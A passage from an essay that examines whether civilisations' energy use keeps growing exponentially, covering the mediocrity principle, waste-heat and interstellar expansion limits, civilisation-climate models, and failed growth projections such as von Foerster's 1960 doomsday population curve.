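| 500 | 441,000 TW | 1,990 TW | 138,000 TW |

The logistic curve falls short of the exponential by the fraction (G − 1) / (G + m − 1), where G is the factor by which the exponential has grown so far and m is the ratio of the ceiling to the starting level. After 60 years G is 3.32, so with m = 100 the shortfall is 2.32 / 102.32, or 2.3%. It reaches 10% after 125 years, when G is about 12. With m = 10,000, a 10% shortfall takes about 350 years.

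A short record can still rule out a low ceiling. With a ceiling of 200 TW, ten times the starting level, the civilisation would be at 54 TW after 60 years, 19% below the unlimited curve, and its statisticians would notice. But a high ceiling predicts practically the same data as no ceiling, so the record should not change the odds someone gave to a high ceiling before seeing it. Almost every ceiling below a star's output is too high to noticeably affect 60 years of growth at 2%.

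### Whether humanity is a typical case

Even if we knew our own growth curve perfectly, we could infer nothing from it about other civilisations without some reason to think them similar to us. The usual reason is the principle of mediocrity, the idea that we should assume we are ordinary until evidence suggests otherwise. Wikipedia's article *Mediocrity principle* traces it to the same Sebastian von Hoerner, who wrote in 1961 that anything seemingly peculiar to us is "one out of many and is probably average".

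Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, applied the principle to civilisations and concluded that about half of them are more advanced than ours. He acknowledged that a single case gives an estimate of the average but no estimate of the error. In the interview *von Hoerner on SETI*, he told Mirjana Gearhart that the assumption that we are average has the best chance of being right, but that we have "not the slightest idea of how wrong it is".

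He also saw a bias, since only someone on an inhabited planet can ask how common inhabited planets are. The same bias affects estimates of how common growth is. Suppose that at first we consider every value equally likely for the share of civilisations that grow exponentially at some stage, so that the expected share is one half. If we picked one civilisation at random and found that it had grown, the expected share would rise to two thirds, with a 5% chance that the true share was still below 22%. But humanity is not a random pick. If only civilisations whose industry has grown compile energy statistics, our own case was bound to be one of growth whatever the true share, and the expected share stays at one half.

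Humanity is also, so far, an example only of a civilisation that began to grow. The argument requires one that grew until it used the output of a star, and nobody has observed that. A typical baby doubles its birth weight in about five months. Someone who had seen only that baby could be right that it was typical and still be wrong to project that it would keep doubling at that rate and weigh 59,000 tonnes at the age of ten.

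*The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) defends the assumption that we are typical as a sensible way to bet. It imagines a meeting where the organisers put a white or a black hat on each participant. If most of the hats are white, a participant who assumes that he is typical will bet that his own is white, and will win more often than one who refuses to assume anything. This is correct, but the participant uses what he knows about the other hats to guess his own, whereas we know only our own civilisation and have to guess what the others are like.

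*Superhabitable Worlds* (2014) objects to using the mediocrity principle to infer that most habitable planets are like the Earth. Strictly, the principle states that an item drawn at random from several categories probably comes from the largest one. Astronomers who look for planets like the Earth instead start with the item and infer which category is largest. That inference requires prior knowledge of the categories, which they lack, and it assumes that the Earth is a random draw.

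It is also hard to decide which group humanity is supposed to be typical of. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) asks whether "our situation" means being alive, being intelligent, or living on a planet with a certain chemistry. If we narrow the group until the Earth is sure to be typical of it, we claim only that the Earth is typical of planets like the Earth, which is true but uninformative. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* concludes that the principle of mediocrity is too ambiguous to be useful, because we are typical of some groups and atypical of others.

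Assuming that our moment in time is typical causes particular trouble for the argument about older civilisations. Ćirković and Balbi (2019) argue in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* that typicality in time, unlike typicality in space, can be well defined only within a restricted context, such as the lifetime of the Sun. The argument about older civilisations depends on their being millions of years old. If such lifetimes are normal, humanity is less than 270 years into an industrial period that could last a million years or more, which puts us in its first 0.03%. Anyone who makes the argument must therefore accept that our moment is extremely unusual. They can still suppose that our start is typical, but typicality gives no reason to think that later stages resemble this one. The assumption of long lifetimes also contradicts von Hoerner's estimate that half of all civilisations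 are ahead of us, because if most are that old and have kept what they learned, nearly all are ahead.

The principle can also be applied to traits other than growth. Von Hoerner used it in 1975 to argue that other civilisations share our problems. He thought that intelligence and competition naturally lead to overpopulation and the risk of self-destruction, so every emerging civilisation probably faces them. The survivors might protect themselves so thoroughly that they stop changing. If humanity is a guide to other civilisations, its dangers and its caution are as relevant as its energy statistics, and they suggest a future other than continued growth.

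### An unusual stretch of history

Some critics think that recent growth is a poor sample even of human history. Energy use, population and resource consumption all began to grow faster after about 1950, a change known as the Great Acceleration. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025) suggest in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* that expecting endless exponential growth may be a human bias that comes from these conditions. Gurovich's data begin in 1965, so they all come from this period.

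Likavčan (2025), in *The Grass of the Universe*, adds that the growth assumption relies on a "warped" picture of history as a series of ever larger expansions. That picture fits neither long-run human history nor the full range of human societies. Haqq-Misra and Baum give the example of the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, who are "without question intelligent" but whose population has not grown exponentially. They also observe that populations that did grow exponentially often did so in ways that could not last.

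The !Kung San are good evidence that intelligence does not automatically lead to growth, and so that fewer species may industrialise than we might think. But the extrapolation concerns civilisations that already have industry, and one fast-growing society can determine a planet's total energy use. Earth's energy use rose even though most of its societies did not industrialise by themselves.

The Great Acceleration is also a weaker objection to the assumed rate of growth than to the assumption that growth will continue. In von Hoerner's population figures, the growth rate rose 40-fold over 2,000 years to reach 2%, so it began at about 0.05%. Even that is well above the 0.003% a year that would raise energy use to the Sun's output within a million years. But if rapid growth is the exception in human history, we have no particular reason to expect the present burst to continue forever.

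People also tend to make projections while growth is fast. Von Hoerner's 1975 paper lists growth rates from the boom years: 2% a year for world population, 4.6% for the number of scientists and engineers, and 7% for Western energy use. At 7% a year, he calculated, humanity would need the Sun's whole output in 450 years. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis note that growth in energy use has since slowed to about 2%, which more than triples that time. Von Hoerner also took seriously a 1960 curve by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that projected an infinite world population in 2026. But he seriously extrapolated only a few generations ahead. Over thousands of years, he wrote, extrapolation does not work, and one has to argue from general grounds such as the laws of physics.

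Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) suggests that we extrapolate growth because everyone we have met, and everyone our grandparents met, has lived with it, so we find any other course hard to imagine. This is plausible, but only a handful of cases support the idea that booms produce projections. Dyson and Kardashev wrote during the same boom but chose a growth rate of 1% a year, well below the rates around them. If the boom influenced them, it did so by making continued growth seem to need little defence.

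### All, most or at least one

The claim that older civilisations have followed our curve can mean that all of them did, that most did, or that at least one did. Our one short record supports some of these versions much better than others, and which version is needed depends on what the argument is used for.

Searching for Dyson spheres requires only a weak assumption about other civilisations. Dyson argued that whatever the laws of physics allow will happen somewhere, given enough space and time. Von Hoerner called this the "ergodic principle" of civilisations and found it very convincing. He used it against his own suggestion that civilisations stagnate in order to survive, telling Gearhart that he could not see how this would hold in a billion cases without an exception or two. The principle does not assume that any behaviour is typical, so criticisms of the mediocrity principle do not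 apply to it, but it does require many civilisations with independent fates.

Describing a particular civilisation requires more evidence. Suppose astronomers found industrial gases in the atmosphere of a planet much older than ours. To say that its inhabitants can probably harness the power of a star, we would need to know that most old civilisations can. To estimate how many Type II civilisations the Galaxy contains, we would also need a figure for the share that get that far, which humanity's record does not provide. Even for the Earth, only four of the ten scenarios that Haqq-Misra and colleagues drew up for the next thousand years involve continued growth.

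Hart, Tipler and Kurzweil inferred from the lack of visible neighbours that humanity is alone, which is the most demanding use of the extrapolation. If each of N older civilisations independently has a chance f of following the curve all the way, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

| Chance for each civilisation | 3 civilisations | 10 | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
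| 1% | 3% | 10% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 3% | 63% |

Suppose each civilisation has a 1% chance of success and astronomers would certainly notice any that succeeded. Seeing none would then be strong evidence against 300 older civilisations, but we would expect to see none if there were only three or ten. Kurzweil reasoned about millions of civilisations, of which only a few need to follow the curve. But his conclusion that there are none also rules out a Galaxy with three, which requires nearly every civilisation to follow it. Haqq-Misra and Baum's proposal that exponential growth may be unsustainable everywhere would remove even the weaker conclusion that there are not many civilisations, since the chance of success would then be close to zero.

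A successful search would not settle what most civilisations do either. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the first civilisation we detect will probably be unusually "loud", with exceptionally strong signs of technology, and may be in a brief or even final phase. The reason is that astronomers can see brighter objects from farther away. Suppose a civilisation is loud for only a millionth of its life but gives off 1% of its lifetime's observable energy in that time, making it 10,000 times brighter than its own average. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so we could see it from 100 times as far away, in a volume of space a million times larger. The larger volume exactly makes up for the shortness of the loud phase, so civilisations with a brighter phase of the same length would dominate the detections.

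The first example astronomers find of something may be unusual. The first planets they securely detected outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, the spinning remnant of an exploded star, which is a very unusual place for a planet. Similarly, finding one civilisation that used most of its star's light would prove that growth can go that far, but we would still not know whether other civilisations had stopped growing centuries after they began, or whether this one was about to stop.

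## Physical limits on exponential growth

We cannot infer a distant ceiling on growth from a short record, but we can calculate some ceilings from physics. This makes premise 4, that physics and resources leave room for the level in question, easier to test than the premise that growth continues. For a civilisation growing as ours has, the nearest ceiling is the amount of heat its planet can get rid of.

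### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car engine loses most of its fuel's energy as heat straight away, and the rest becomes heat when friction and air resistance stop the car. A planet can shed this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the rates of the time, the heat it produced would rival the energy arriving from the Sun within two hundred years.

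Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam derive the limit in *Waste Heat and Habitability* by balancing the energy each square metre of the Earth gains against the energy it loses.

1. Sunlight arrives at S = 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts a disc of light but has four times the area of that disc, so the average is 340. It reflects a fraction A = 0.3 and absorbs the other 238.
2. The surface radiates σT⁴, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is a physical constant. The atmosphere sends some of this back, so only a fraction τ escapes. Without industry, 238 = τσT₀⁴, where T₀ is about 288 K (15 °C).
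3. Waste heat adds Q watts per square metre, so 238 + Q = τσT⁴.
4. Dividing one balance by the other removes τ and σ and leaves (T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + Q/238.

For 10 K of warming, T is 298 K and (298/288)⁴ is 1.146, so Q is 0.146 × 238, or about 35 watts per square metre. Today's energy use is about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the human-caused increase in the greenhouse effect, so waste heat contributes almost nothing to current global warming. Waste heat would have to grow by a factor of 870 to reach 35 watts per square metre, which would take about 680 years at 1% a year or 340 years at 2%.

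The table repeats the sum for other amounts of warming, rounded to ten years.

| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat (W/m²) | Years at 1% | Years at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | the most that von Hoerner thought safe | 3.3 | 440 | 220 |
| 6 K | possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 630 | 310 |
| 10 K | heat stress in many species | 35 | 680 | 340 |
| 12 K | large areas too hot for humans | 42 | 700 | 350 |
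| 42 K | oceans start to escape into space | 172 | 840 | 420 |

The date of disaster depends little on which of these temperatures counts as disaster. At 1% annual growth, the loss of the oceans comes only about 210 years after a biodiversity collapse.

The model is crude and probably underestimates the warming. For a waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre it gives 0.36 K, while detailed climate simulations of industrial regions gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. It also leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as extra water vapour, that would add to the warming. Correcting for an underestimate of this size would make the date a few decades earlier.

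Balbi and Lingam say that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years at 1% growth. Their figure is longer than 680 years because they count from around 1800, when humanity used about a thirtieth of its present power.

They also calculate that a species confined to such a planet cannot get beyond about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which looks like a mistake. Type 0.9 is 10¹⁵ watts, or 2 watts per square metre, and by their own formula that would warm the Earth by only 0.6 K. Warming of 12 K corresponds to Type 1.03, and the loss of the oceans to Type 1.09. The limit is therefore slightly above Sagan's Type 1.0 and far below Type II.

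### Efficiency, solar power and shade

More efficient machines do little to put off the limit. An efficient engine gets more work out of its fuel, but that work also turns into heat, so the total heat per unit of fuel stays the same. If a civilisation somehow kept nine tenths of its heat off the planet, it could use ten times as much power for the same warming. Growth of 1% a year produces a tenfold rise in 231 years, so the civilisation would reach the limit after 911 years instead of 680. At 2% a year, it would reach the limit after about 460 years instead of 340. The delay would matter to the people affected, but it is negligible for a civilisation a million years ahead of us.

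Solar panels heat the planet only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If the ground reflects a fraction A of sunlight and the panels a fraction Aₛ, each watt of power adds (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ) watts of heat. For perfectly black panels on a planet like ours, this is 0.3 watts. A civilisation can therefore use 3.3 times as much power for the same added heat, which delays the date it reaches a given heat limit by about 120 years at 1% annual growth and 60 years at 2%.

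Solar panels that reflect exactly as much sunlight as the ground add no heat, but the planet's area limits how much power they can supply. If they were perfectly efficient and covered the whole planet, including the oceans, they would supply 238 watts per square metre. Energy use growing at 1% a year would reach that in about 870 years. Black panels covering the planet would supply 340 watts per square metre and warm it by 27 K.

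A civilisation could also offset its waste heat by blocking some sunlight with reflective particles in the air or shades in orbit. Even if it blocked all sunlight, waste heat above 238 watts per square metre would make the planet warmer than it is now. Compared with accepting 10 K of warming, blocking all sunlight would allow less than 200 more years of growth at 1% a year.

### The growth rate

The date depends most on the growth rate. Von Hoerner made the same calculation in 1975 with a limit of 2,100 TW, which corresponds to about 1 °C of warming and was 317 times the energy use of 1972. At the 7% annual growth he assumed, energy use would reach that limit in 82 years.

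Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search*, repeated the calculation with a limit of 12 K of warming, at which they expect heat stress to make the whole planet unbearable for people. This limit allows energy use of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. They found that humanity would reach it in 2370 if energy use grew by 2% a year, the rate since 1975, or in 2290 at 2.6%, the rate since 1850. With solar power alone, the dates were 2430 and 2330.

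About two thirds of the gap between von Hoerner's date of 2054 and Mullan and Haqq-Misra's date of 2370 comes from the growth rate. With 2% growth, von Hoerner's stricter limit would be reached around 2263. Mullan and Haqq-Misra also find that the record is adequately fitted by a logistic curve that levels off at 63 TW and never comes near the limit. They chose that ceiling arbitrarily, to illustrate the point.

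Faster growth shortens the time to each limit. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) write this time as t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k depends on how far away the limit is. For waste heat that would bring the Earth to the boiling point of water, k is about 10, which gives about 1,000 years at 1% annual growth. The power demand of artificial intelligence has recently grown by 15% a year, and at that rate the limit would be reached in about 67 years.

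That last figure is too short even on their own assumptions, because it requires all energy use to grow at 15% from now on. They say AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At 15% growth, AI would need at least 28 more years to match the rest of the world's energy use today. The result is still striking, since a century of such growth would achieve what takes a millennium at 1%.

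Their figures also show that an enormous store of fuel gives little protection against exponential growth. The deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, would last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If use grew by 1% a year, it would last about 1,900 years, and the heat from burning it would make the planet uninhabitable long before then.

### Moving into space

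Moving industry into space would get around the waste-heat limit, because a large structure there could radiate from a far larger area. A shell at the distance Dyson proposed, twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is, could radiate the Sun's whole output at about 277 K, or 4 °C. Waste heat therefore does not rule out a Type II civilisation. But humanity's power use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output, and only about ten of those doublings could happen on Earth. The other 34 would have to happen in space, and the move would have to start within a few centuries.

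Physics allows this, but Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a civilisation would manage it in time. They list three possible courses: growth until the planet becomes uninhabitable, an end to growth, or expansion into space.

Expansion into space cannot sustain exponential growth indefinitely, however high the maximum speed. Suppose a civilisation spreads outwards at a constant speed v. After t years its territory is a sphere of radius vt, with a volume proportional to t³, so the volume grows by a fraction 3/t each year. This is 3% after 100 years, 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000 years. The rate does not depend on v, so a faster civilisation has a larger territory at every date but the same percentage growth.

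The same calculation gives the size at which growth has to slow. If a civilisation fills a sphere of radius R and grows at a rate r with a constant density of people or industry, the edge of the sphere has to move outward at rR/3. It reaches the speed of light, c, when R = 3c/r, which is 300 light years at 1% annual growth and 150 at 2%. McInnes called this sphere, which is tiny compared with the Galaxy, the "light cage" in 2002.

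Estimates of how long it takes to reach the cage vary widely because they make different assumptions about living space. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) reports that McInnes got 8,000 years at 1% annual growth by starting from a sphere the size of the Earth. His method keeps the number of people per cubic kilometre constant even though space is mostly empty, so it requires far more living room than the stars provide. Von Hoerner counted habitable planets and got only 500 years at 2%. Even this is probably too long, because at the density of stars he assumed, his sphere would hold about 31,000 stars, not the 500,000 he gives. Correcting this reduces the time to about 380 years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra, with newer data on planets and population growth of around 1%, get 800 to 1,400 years.

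Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that energy use growing at 1% a year would reach the limit about 4,400 years from now, 1,300 years after it matched the Sun's output. Real ships would be slower than light, so growth would reach the limit sooner. If they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, the cage's radius would be ten times smaller, and 1% growth would reach it about 690 years earlier.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes* follows McInnes in saying that society collapses at the cage unless growth becomes logistic first. The mathematics shows only that growth has to slow, and a falling birth rate would slow it as surely as a famine. The limit doesn't stop expansion either. Wright and colleagues, who defend the idea that spacefaring species spread, allow up to a billion years for filling the Galaxy. So premise 4 can still hold for very old civilisations, provided it doesn't assume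 a fixed percentage growth rate.

### Energy use and reach

Kardashev's types combine two kinds of growth, in the power that a civilisation uses and in the region from which it can draw resources. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis separate them. They plot energy use against the radius of the region and draw a line through the values for a planet, a star, a galaxy and the observable universe. They call this line the luminosity limit, the most energy that a civilisation could get from starlight within a given radius:

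E ≈ 10¹³·⁴ × R¹·⁵

Here E is in joules a year and R is in metres. They stress that the line is an upper limit, not a path civilisations must follow. No civilisation could reach it, because some useful energy is always lost in conversion.

The formula is a rougher limit than they suggest, and works only as an approximate guide across very large ranges. Their radius for a Type II civilisation is that of the bubble of gas that the Sun blows around itself, about 230 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Dyson's much smaller shell would capture the same sunlight, so it would exceed the formula's limit by a factor of about 3,000. The real limit at that distance is the Sun's output.

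Their observation that energy use and reach need not rise together comes from Haqq-Misra and colleagues' ten scenarios for the next thousand years, and does not depend on the formula. In one scenario, people use resources from Mercury to the edge of the solar system on about three times today's energy. In another, they range from Venus to Neptune on only a third more than today. Only one of the ten exceeds Type I, with about 17,000 times today's energy use. The scenarios are imagined, so they don't show what is likely, but they do show that a civilisation spread across a planetary system could use little more power than ours.

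A star can also supply energy in forms other than starlight. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suggest that a civilisation could pull matter off a star and release its energy directly. They speculate that some known pairs of stars, in which one draws gas from the other, may be examples of this, although there is no evidence that they are. The most energy a civilisation could get this way is the star's mass multiplied by the speed of light squared. For the Sun this is 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, as much as it radiates at its present rate in over 14 trillion years. A Type II civilisation whose energy use grew by 1% a year would use it all in about 2,600 years.

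### Models of a civilisation and its planet

Waste heat takes centuries to matter, but a civilisation can damage its planet much sooner in other ways. *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) uses simple equations to model a population that harvests a resource. Using the resource helps the population grow but also pushes the planet away from the conditions in which the population arose. The model runs ended in three broad ways.

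- Sustainability: the population and the temperature rise and then level off. This happens when the civilisation switches early enough from a resource that does great harm, such as oil, to one that does less, such as sunlight.
- Die-off: the population overshoots what the changed planet can support, then falls quickly to a steady level well below its peak. In an account that the World Economic Forum (2018) published, Frank compares this to losing seven out of every ten people you know, and doubts whether a complex civilisation could survive it.
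- Collapse: the population falls rapidly towards zero. In some runs this happens even though the civilisation has changed to a cleaner resource, because it changed too late.

Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, made the planet more realistic by adding a climate model, and assumed that the civilisation gets all its energy by burning fuel. In their equations, carbon dioxide affects the population in two ways. It serves as a measure of technology, so every extra 30 parts per million raises the growth rate by an amount equal to the pre-industrial rate. It also causes warming, which raises the death rate in proportion to the square of the temperature change. At 5 K, this increase cancels the pre-industrial growth rate. Food supply sets a maximum population. They fitted the model to the Earth's record from 1820 onwards, and it closely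 follows the rise in population and temperature.

Whether climate or food ends growth depends mainly on γ, which measures how fast the planet would warm with the population at its maximum, relative to how fast the population grows. When γ is well below 1, the population reaches its maximum before the climate can limit growth. For the Earth γ is 1.94, so warming matters early. When the Earth was modelled in other orbits and with other starting levels of carbon dioxide, warming stopped growth well before the population reached its maximum over a significant part of the range.

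The result is less gloomy than it sounds, because the model leaves out any response by the civilisation and the slow natural removal of carbon dioxide. In its equations, the gas builds up as long as anyone is alive, so the temperature cannot settle until the population is zero. As the planet warms, the equations hold the population near its maximum divided by 1 + (warming/5 K)², which is half the maximum at 5 K and a fifth at 10 K. Decline is therefore inevitable in the model, and the informative result is how early it begins. The paper recommends that future work include the civilisation's response.

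A civilisation can avoid this kind of damage, unlike waste heat, by changing its source of energy. The models therefore have little bearing on premise 4. They are more relevant to premise 3, because they show how growth could end at a few times our present power use, long before any civilisation runs out of physical room.

### Limits on energy and limits on technology

None of these limits applies directly to technology. An LED lamp gives several times as much light per watt as the filament bulb it replaced, so a society that changed all its bulbs would have better lighting and use less energy. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suggest that advances such as general artificial intelligence could raise efficiency so quickly that a civilisation keeps developing without an exponentially growing supply of energy. Nachtrieb and Smith list efficiency gains among the things that could slow the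 growth of AI's demand for power before it reaches a physical limit.

Computing is still far from its physical limits. By Landauer's principle, published in 1961, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A civilisation that held its power use at 20 TW could therefore erase up to 7 × 10³³ bits a second. Kurzweil estimated the world's total computing in 2000 at 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If each calculation erased one bit, computing could grow almost 10¹⁷-fold from that level with no increase in power. In practice a calculation erases many bits, so the possible growth is smaller, though still vast.

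The margin is finite, though, and Kurzweil's projection exceeds it. If each calculation erased one bit, the 10⁶⁹ calculations a second he expected by 2100 would need about 3 × 10⁴⁸ watts at room temperature. By Gray's figure, that is roughly 300 times the power of all the stars in the observable universe. Computers as cold as deep space would need about a hundredth as much, still more than all those stars supply. Computers that erase no bits could in principle avoid the limit, but nobody knows how to build them on any useful scale.

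A civilisation may also not need more power. Thirty billion people using 10 kilowatts each, about the American average, would need 3 × 10¹⁴ watts. This would warm the Earth by about 0.2 K and put them at Type 0.85. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* likewise finds that even populations much larger than today's would use orders of magnitude too little energy to heat the planet directly. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture concerns what a civilisation is able to do, so this civilisation could satisfy it in full. It could know how to enclose its star but remain at Type 0.85 because nothing it wants requires more power.

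## Projections that failed because growth slowed

Several well-known growth curves of the twentieth century flattened within decades of someone projecting them forward, although the physical limits on growth are centuries away. These cases test premise 3, that nothing ends growth before it reaches the projected level. This section covers only trends that slowed, so it can show why projections fail but not how often they do.

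### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot projected that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, which produces a logistic curve. Such curves fit populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people differ because they communicate, and so can cooperate until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then grow faster.

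1. Let the growth rate a rise with the population N, so that a = a₀N^(1/k).
2. The population then grows by dN/dt = aN = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).
3. Solving this gives N = K / (t₀ − t)ᵏ, which becomes infinite in the year t₀.

They fitted K, k and t₀ to 24 estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ, and obtained:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates scatter around this curve by about 7%. The fitted date has a margin of 5.5 years either way, giving a range of 2021 to 2032. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday.

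When von Foerster's paper came out, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he did not expect an infinite population. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources stopped it. Von Foerster also thought that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves.

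Yet the paper defends the extrapolation seriously. It calculates that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, reaching the date required extending the record by only 4%. Kaplan's rule, that an extrapolation is good for at most about as long as the record behind it, would have allowed nearly two thousand years. The curve failed within 40 years, so a long record does not guarantee that a short extrapolation is safe.

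### How the curve stayed accurate for thirty years

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades the real population was above the curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The real population fell below the curve soon afterwards.

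But growth had stopped being hyperbolic long before. Hyperbolic growth needs a growth rate that keeps rising, and Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, dates the peak to 1963, at just over 2% a year. By 2020 the rate was below 1%. The formula implies a rate of 0.99 / (2026.87 − t), which gives 1.5% for 1960 and 2.5% for 1987. Actual growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula implied, which put the population more than 10% above the projection, and the formula then took two decades to catch up. Anyone who checked only the totals would therefore have found the projection accurate in 1990, 27 years after its main assumption had failed.

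Someone who believed the projection could also have moved its doomsday date. *End of the world in 2026?* refits the curve and estimates that the data diverged from it around 2000, but notes that a doomsday near 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) calculates that, under the original formula, the population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. The world actually had about 8.3 billion people by then. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that demographers in dozens of countries were worried about too few births.

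### Why population growth slowed

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that technology had kept pace with population for over 100 generations and would do so for at least three more, so that people would "not starve to death" but "be squeezed to death". They were right about food, the limit that most people feared, as production broadly kept up. But they also assumed, without defending it, that people would go on having large families, which proved wrong. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had made no allowance for parents deciding to have smaller families.

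The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 today, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. The 1960 paper had proposed a "peoplo-stat" as a remedy, which would hold the average family at just over two children, and predicted that it would be extraordinarily hard to build. Some governments limited births by force, most notably China's, but fertility also fell in countries that never did so.

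The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that humanity probably fell below replacement fertility, the level that keeps a population steady, in 2026. Their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), describes a model fitted to data from 236 countries since 1950. Fertility is trending downward in 219 of them, and none of the trends is levelling off. They find that none of the usual explanations accounts for the pattern, and conjecture that modern life itself makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. The blog's commentary puts more weight on birth control.

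Population will keep growing for a while, because the large generations already born have yet to have their children. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier, and expects it in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056.

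The biologist Bystroff fits accelerating growth to population data up to 1970 and attributes the shortfall since then to a decline in the number of people the Earth can support. If he is right, growth slowed because of an external limit rather than choice. However, he infers the decline from the same shortfall it is meant to explain, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. A tightening limit should also raise death rates, but over most of this period people lived longer and had fewer children.

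### Energy, aircraft, spaceflight and chips

Growth in energy use slowed even though use was nowhere near a physical limit. Von Hoerner's 1975 projections assumed growth of 7% a year from about 6.6 TW in 1972, which would have given about 240 TW in 2025. Actual supply grew by an average of 2.0% a year to 19 TW, so the projection was 12 times too high after only two generations.

The oil price rises of the 1970s made energy more expensive and encouraged people to waste less. Demand in rich countries began to level off. Corbet points out that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, and suggests that a civilisation with a stable population may have no strong reason to climb the Kardashev scale. Part of this fall comes from importing goods that other countries use energy to make, so the figure overstates how far demand has been satisfied. Worldwide, energy use per person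 has risen by about a third since 1972.

Population growth accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in energy use since 1972, so most of the growth behind Kardashev's curve would end if the population stopped growing. If only energy use per person kept growing, at its average of nearly 0.6% a year, humanity would match the Sun's output in about 5,400 years instead of 1,550. That delay is trivial for a civilisation a million years older than ours, but an end to growth per person as well, as in the United States, would matter.

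Airliners stopped getting faster soon after the first successful jets. The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 330 km/h and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 900, a rise of about 4.6% a year. At that rate, airliners would cruise at 19,000 km/h in 2026, but they still cruise at about the speed of the 707. Nobody in the industry expected 19,000 km/h, but many people expected supersonic travel to become normal, and Boeing designed the 747 so that airlines could use it for freight once passengers had moved to faster aircraft. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. It burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, because air resistance climbs steeply near the speed of sound, and its noise led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

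Human spaceflight slowed because governments cut its funding. People first landed on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after the first person reached orbit. That summer the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan for a crew to leave for Mars in 1981. NASA instead cancelled the last three planned Moon landings, although it had already built rockets for some of them. The agency's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% within a decade. The United States had won its race with the Soviet Union, and voters had other priorities. Twelve people walked on the Moon, the last of them in December 1972, and nobody else had done so by December 2026.

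Chip clock speeds grew by about 30% a year from 1971 to 2004, then slowed because of a physical limit. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 million cycles per second in 1971, and its fastest chip of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion. Intel had expected that chip's design to reach 10 billion, but in October 2004 it cancelled a version at 4 billion. Engineers had been able to raise the speed because smaller transistors ran on lower voltages, which kept the heat down. Once transistors became small enough to leak current when switched off, the voltage could not drop much further, and faster chips overheated. The fastest desktop chips of 2024 ran at just over 6 billion cycles per second, whereas growth at the old rate would have given nearly 700 billion.

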